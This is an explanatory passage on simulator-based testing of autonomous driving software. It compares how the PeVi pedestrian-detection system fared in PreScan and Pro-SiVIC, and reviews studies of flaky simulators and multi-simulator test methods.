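The 400 scenarios produced 229 violations in PreScan and 116 in Pro-SiVIC, and only 78 were violations in both. In Pro-SiVIC, PeVi detected the pedestrian in 45 of the other 151 PreScan violations, and in the remaining 106 the car and the pedestrian no longer came close enough for the run to be critical. Of the 171 scenarios in which PeVi detected the pedestrian in PreScan, 38 became violations in Pro-SiVIC and 19 stopped being critical. The detection verdict changed in 83 scenarios and the criticality verdict in another 125, so fewer than half of the 400 kept both verdicts.

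The Pro-SiVIC scenarios gave more consistent results across the two simulators. In PreScan, 212 of the 236 violations remained, and PeVi's detection verdict stayed the same in every run that was still critical. But 124 runs were no longer critical, including 100 of the 164 in which PeVi had detected the pedestrian.

Borg and colleagues suggest that the 83 changes in detection could come from the way the pedestrian moves, from PeVi's implementation or from the simulators' sensor models. They did not test these causes separately, and it remains unclear why detection changed in only one direction.

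The loss of criticality is more surprising. The car and the pedestrian keep a constant speed, so with the same five starting values, the smallest distance between them should be the same in any simulator. Yet in 62 of the PreScan scenarios, that distance differed by 4 metres or more in Pro-SiVIC. A pedestrian walking straight across at 2 metres per second would have to be about two seconds early or late to change it by 4 metres. Borg and colleagues attribute such gaps to how the simulators model movement. A mistake in converting positions and angles between the simulators' coordinate systems could also produce similar gaps.

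Some loss was also to be expected, because each search had picked the closest encounters in its own simulator. The researchers did not rerun harmless scenarios, so the study cannot show how many would have become critical.

Across both directions, 175 violations disappeared. In 130 of them the encounter itself had changed, so they give no information about PeVi's ability to recognise people. The other 45 concern detection, and a PeVi engineer would want to examine those runs first. The two separate verdicts distinguish these groups, which a single label of "safe" or "unsafe" would mix.

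### A time to collision that depends on the sensor

The three scores that guided the search did not transfer equally well.

| Difference between the simulators | PreScan scenarios | Pro-SiVIC scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between car and pedestrian | 4 m or more in 62 | 5 m or more in 59 |
| Distance between warning area and pedestrian | 1 m or more in 48 | More than 1 m in 52 |
| Time to collision (TTC) | 3.5 s or more in 118 | More than 3.5 s in 195 |

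PeVi's TTC comes from the sensor and stays at 4 seconds whether the pedestrian is undetected or far away. A difference of more than 3.5 seconds between simulators therefore means that one recorded an imminent collision and the other recorded a distant pedestrian or none.

Distance can partly separate these two explanations. Of the 195 Pro-SiVIC scenarios with such a difference, at most 124 can have stopped being critical in PreScan, so at least 71 were critical in both simulators. In each of these, the TTC never fell to 3.5 seconds in one of the simulators, so that run can only have been critical because the pedestrian came within a metre of the car. The same run would have passed under a rule based on TTC alone.

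The search is also affected because it minimises TTC. A run in which the sensor misses the pedestrian gets the worst possible TTC score, even though the test is meant to find this kind of failure. Only the two distance scores can keep such a run in the search.

Testers can avoid the problem by calculating TTC from ground truth. Borg and colleagues recommend scores that depend as little as possible on sensor models. They expect a search without the TTC score to give more consistent results, but they did not try one.

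Even a simulator's record of collisions can be wrong. *ICSFuzz* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) searched for collisions that CARLA's built-in detector fails to report. It compared the detector's output with the objects' true outlines, simplified to boxes, and found 473 unreported collisions of ten types in 36 hours. In one, the corner of a car hits the rear wheel of a bicycle and knocks it over, but CARLA records nothing. Such cases are rare in ordinary testing, and made up less than 0.03% of the collisions found by DriveFuzz, which was not designed to look for them. Checking the outlines directly adds little overhead, though boxes can overlap slightly before the objects inside them touch.

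### Two diagnoses of one system

The conditions under which PeVi fails mostly differed between the simulators. The PreScan decision tree splits the runs mainly by the car's speed, with most violations above 68 km/h. Another 45 violations occurred at lower speeds when the pedestrian's walking direction was above 120 degrees, on a scale from 40 to 160, but that group also contains runs without a violation.

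In Pro-SiVIC, most violations involved people walking in a direction above about 100 degrees at a speed of at least 1.17 metres per second. Violations were also common at car speeds of 15 to 17 metres per second in Pro-SiVIC, but not in PreScan. An engineer would start by investigating fast driving if they had only PreScan, but the direction in which people walk if they had only Pro-SiVIC.

The one shared finding, that every generated run at 72 km/h or more was a violation, is the best candidate for a real weakness in PeVi. Still, some fast runs that were violations in PreScan were not violations in Pro-SiVIC. Only 78 of all the PreScan violations recurred there, so at least 103 of the 181 above 68 km/h did not. Many of these runs may have stopped being violations because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close, which would leave the finding about detection intact. Readers cannot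 check this because the published counts are not broken down by speed.

### Other differences between the two set-ups

Borg and colleagues used a very simple scene, with a straight road, no buildings beside it and no shadow from the pedestrian. They see no reason to think the disagreements would disappear in a more complex scene, but they did not test one.

The pedestrians in the two simulators looked and moved differently. PreScan's was a man who swung his arms as he ran, while Pro-SiVIC's was a woman in different clothes who pumped her arms like a sprinter. Mountains also hid the horizon in Pro-SiVIC. Any of these differences could affect a camera system, so the pedestrian's appearance may have caused some of the 83 changes in detection. That would still be a useful result, because people on real streets differ at least as much.

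The PeVi software also ran too slowly to keep up with Pro-SiVIC, which sends data every 40 milliseconds, and lost about one message in five. Each loss left a gap of 80 milliseconds, in which a car at 20 metres per second travels 1.6 metres, more than the 1-metre threshold for a near miss. The researchers therefore ran every Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times, used the most frequent measurements, and found that the lost messages then had no effect on the results. They describe no such repeats for PreScan, so it is not known how often a PreScan verdict would have changed if the same scenario had been run there again.

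### The same run twice in one simulator

A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails with no change to the software or the test. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how common this is in driving tests. They distinguish hard flakiness, where the verdict changes, from soft flakiness, where a measured value such as the smallest distance varies. They generated random scenarios and ran each one ten times. The table shows how often repeated runs gave different verdicts on whether the car kept a safe distance from other vehicles.

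| Simulator and driving software | Scenarios | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA with its built-in autopilot | 1,000 | 66 (6.6%) |
| CARLA with Pylot | 1,000 | 64 (6.4%) |
| CARLA with Transfuser | 100 | 4 (4%) |
| BeamNG with its own driver | 1,000 | 744 (74.4%) |

BeamNG is a simulator that models in detail how car bodies deform. In a simpler BeamNG test, where the car only had to stay in its lane on an empty road, fewer than 1% of the verdicts changed. The high rate in the table therefore cannot be due to the simulator alone.

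Flaky tests can't all be discarded as glitches. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 and found that 28 showed ordinary variations, such as a car that hits another vehicle in one run and avoids it in the next. In 11 others, a car became unstable, for example by starting to spin. Only one was physically impossible, with streets that vanished.

Some of these may be real failures that a single run would miss. With Pylot, running each scenario once revealed 19 failures to keep a safe distance, while taking the worst of ten runs revealed 66.

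Driving software can itself behave randomly, so Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, used a system whose randomness they could control. They ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each, and the number or type of violations varied between runs in 40 (31.3%). Collisions with other vehicles varied most. At one junction with stop signs, the ego vehicle drove through safely in one run, hit a red car in another and got stuck facing it in a third.

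Collisions with pedestrians did not vary. This is encouraging for pedestrian tests, but it may only mean that the car rarely or never hit a pedestrian.

MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, produced identical results in all ten runs of 200 scenarios. The driving software and scenarios differed from those used with CARLA, so the results are not directly comparable, but they show that a simulator can be fully repeatable. Osikowicz and colleagues list several possible reasons why CARLA is not. Tasks that run in parallel may finish in a different order each time, tiny rounding differences can grow into different manoeuvres, and some programs depend on the computer's real clock. They add that the makers of game engines, on which many simulators are built, may prioritise fast graphics over exact repetition.

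One recommendation is to run at least 30 scenarios ten times each before a study, which takes about 25 hours at five minutes per run. Comparisons between simulators need the same check. If 6% of verdicts change when testers repeat the runs in one simulator, a similar rate of change after switching to another is not evidence that the simulators differ.

### Requiring two simulators to agree

One response to such disagreements is to count a failure only if it occurs in two simulators. *Two is Better Than One* (2023), which calls such a pair "digital siblings", generates tests in each simulator and then runs them in the other. The pair was better than either simulator alone at predicting failures in a digital twin, a simulation built to match one particular vehicle, in this case a small-scale self-driving car.

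The weakness of this method is that each search can spend hours on failures that occur only in its own simulator. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) present an alternative, MultiSim, in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*. MultiSim runs every candidate test in both simulators during the search and favours those with similar, dangerous results. They tested three lane-keeping systems in BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey, varying only the shape of the road. To check a failure, they reran it five times in each simulator the search had not used and counted it as valid only if the car left its lane every time.

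On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for searches in one simulator. The single-simulator searches faced a stricter test, because their failures had to be confirmed in two other simulators, while failures from a pair had to be confirmed in only one. If each of the two other simulators independently confirmed 68.5% of the failures from a single one, both would confirm 47% (0.685 × 0.685). The gap between 47% and 70% could therefore arise even if agreement between two simulators made confirmation by a third no more likely. The 5-point advantage over digital siblings does not have this problem, since both methods needed one confirmation.

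How well a pair of simulators works depends on the system being tested. BeamNG and Donkey produced valid failures 99% of the time for one system and 98% for another, but only 25% for the third. For that third system, BeamNG and Udacity reached 80%. Sorokin and colleagues think that some pairs are better at exposing control faults and others at exposing perception faults. A tester does not know in advance which kind of fault a system has, so a pair that works well for one system may not work well for the next.

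A program trained to predict where two simulators would disagree predicted disagreements mainly on roads that fell between those the car failed on and those it passed on. On these roads a small difference in steering can change the verdict, so a disagreement may show how narrow the car's margin is.

A rule that counts a violation only when both simulators show it would have kept 290 of PeVi's 465 violations. It would have dropped the 45 runs in which PeVi missed the pedestrian only in PreScan and the 38 in which it did so only in Pro-SiVIC. Borg and colleagues describe Pro-SiVIC as specialised in accurate sensor models and PreScan as focused on mechanics. If that is right, Pro-SiVIC's detection results deserve more weight, and dropping the 38 runs would be a mistake. Faults that appear in both simulators are good candidates to repair first, but a failure's absence from one simulator is a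 poor reason to ignore it.

Checking a verdict in a second simulator cannot replace a road test, because two simulators can share the same error. Udacity and Donkey, for example, run on the same game engine. All the confirmations in the MultiSim study came from another simulator rather than a road test.

### Agreement between a simple and a detailed simulator

Most runs in a test are harmless, so a high rate of agreement between two simulators may only mean that the easy runs pass in both. If a random 10% of runs failed in each simulator, independently of the other, the verdicts would match on 82% of runs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but only 1% of runs would fail in both.

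*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared simple, fast simulators with detailed, slow ones by running 592 scenarios in both kinds, using two driving systems. The two kinds gave the same verdict in 78.5% of runs for one system and 62.3% for the other, but only 1.7% of all runs failed in both.

One of their tests closely resembles PeVi's. A pedestrian crosses in front of a car with automatic braking, and the run fails if the car comes within a metre of the pedestrian while still moving. In the detailed simulator, CARLA, the software has to find the pedestrian in laser-sensor data. The simple simulator gives the software the pedestrian's true position and uses a simplified model of the car's motion.

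In three hours, searches in the simple simulator alone ran 663 scenarios on average, and about 17 of the failures they found also occurred in CARLA. Searches in CARLA alone ran 360 scenarios but found 76 failures. Sorokin and colleagues trained a program to predict when the two simulators would agree, and used the simple one only when it predicted agreement. This raised the average to 247 confirmed failures in the same amount of time, not counting the time needed to collect the training data.

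The researchers took a sample of the scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator and reran them in CARLA, where 20% failed.

The simple simulator could help testers find critical crossings for PeVi quickly, but it bypasses detection, so they would need simulated sensor data to learn whether any of those crossings was also a safety violation.
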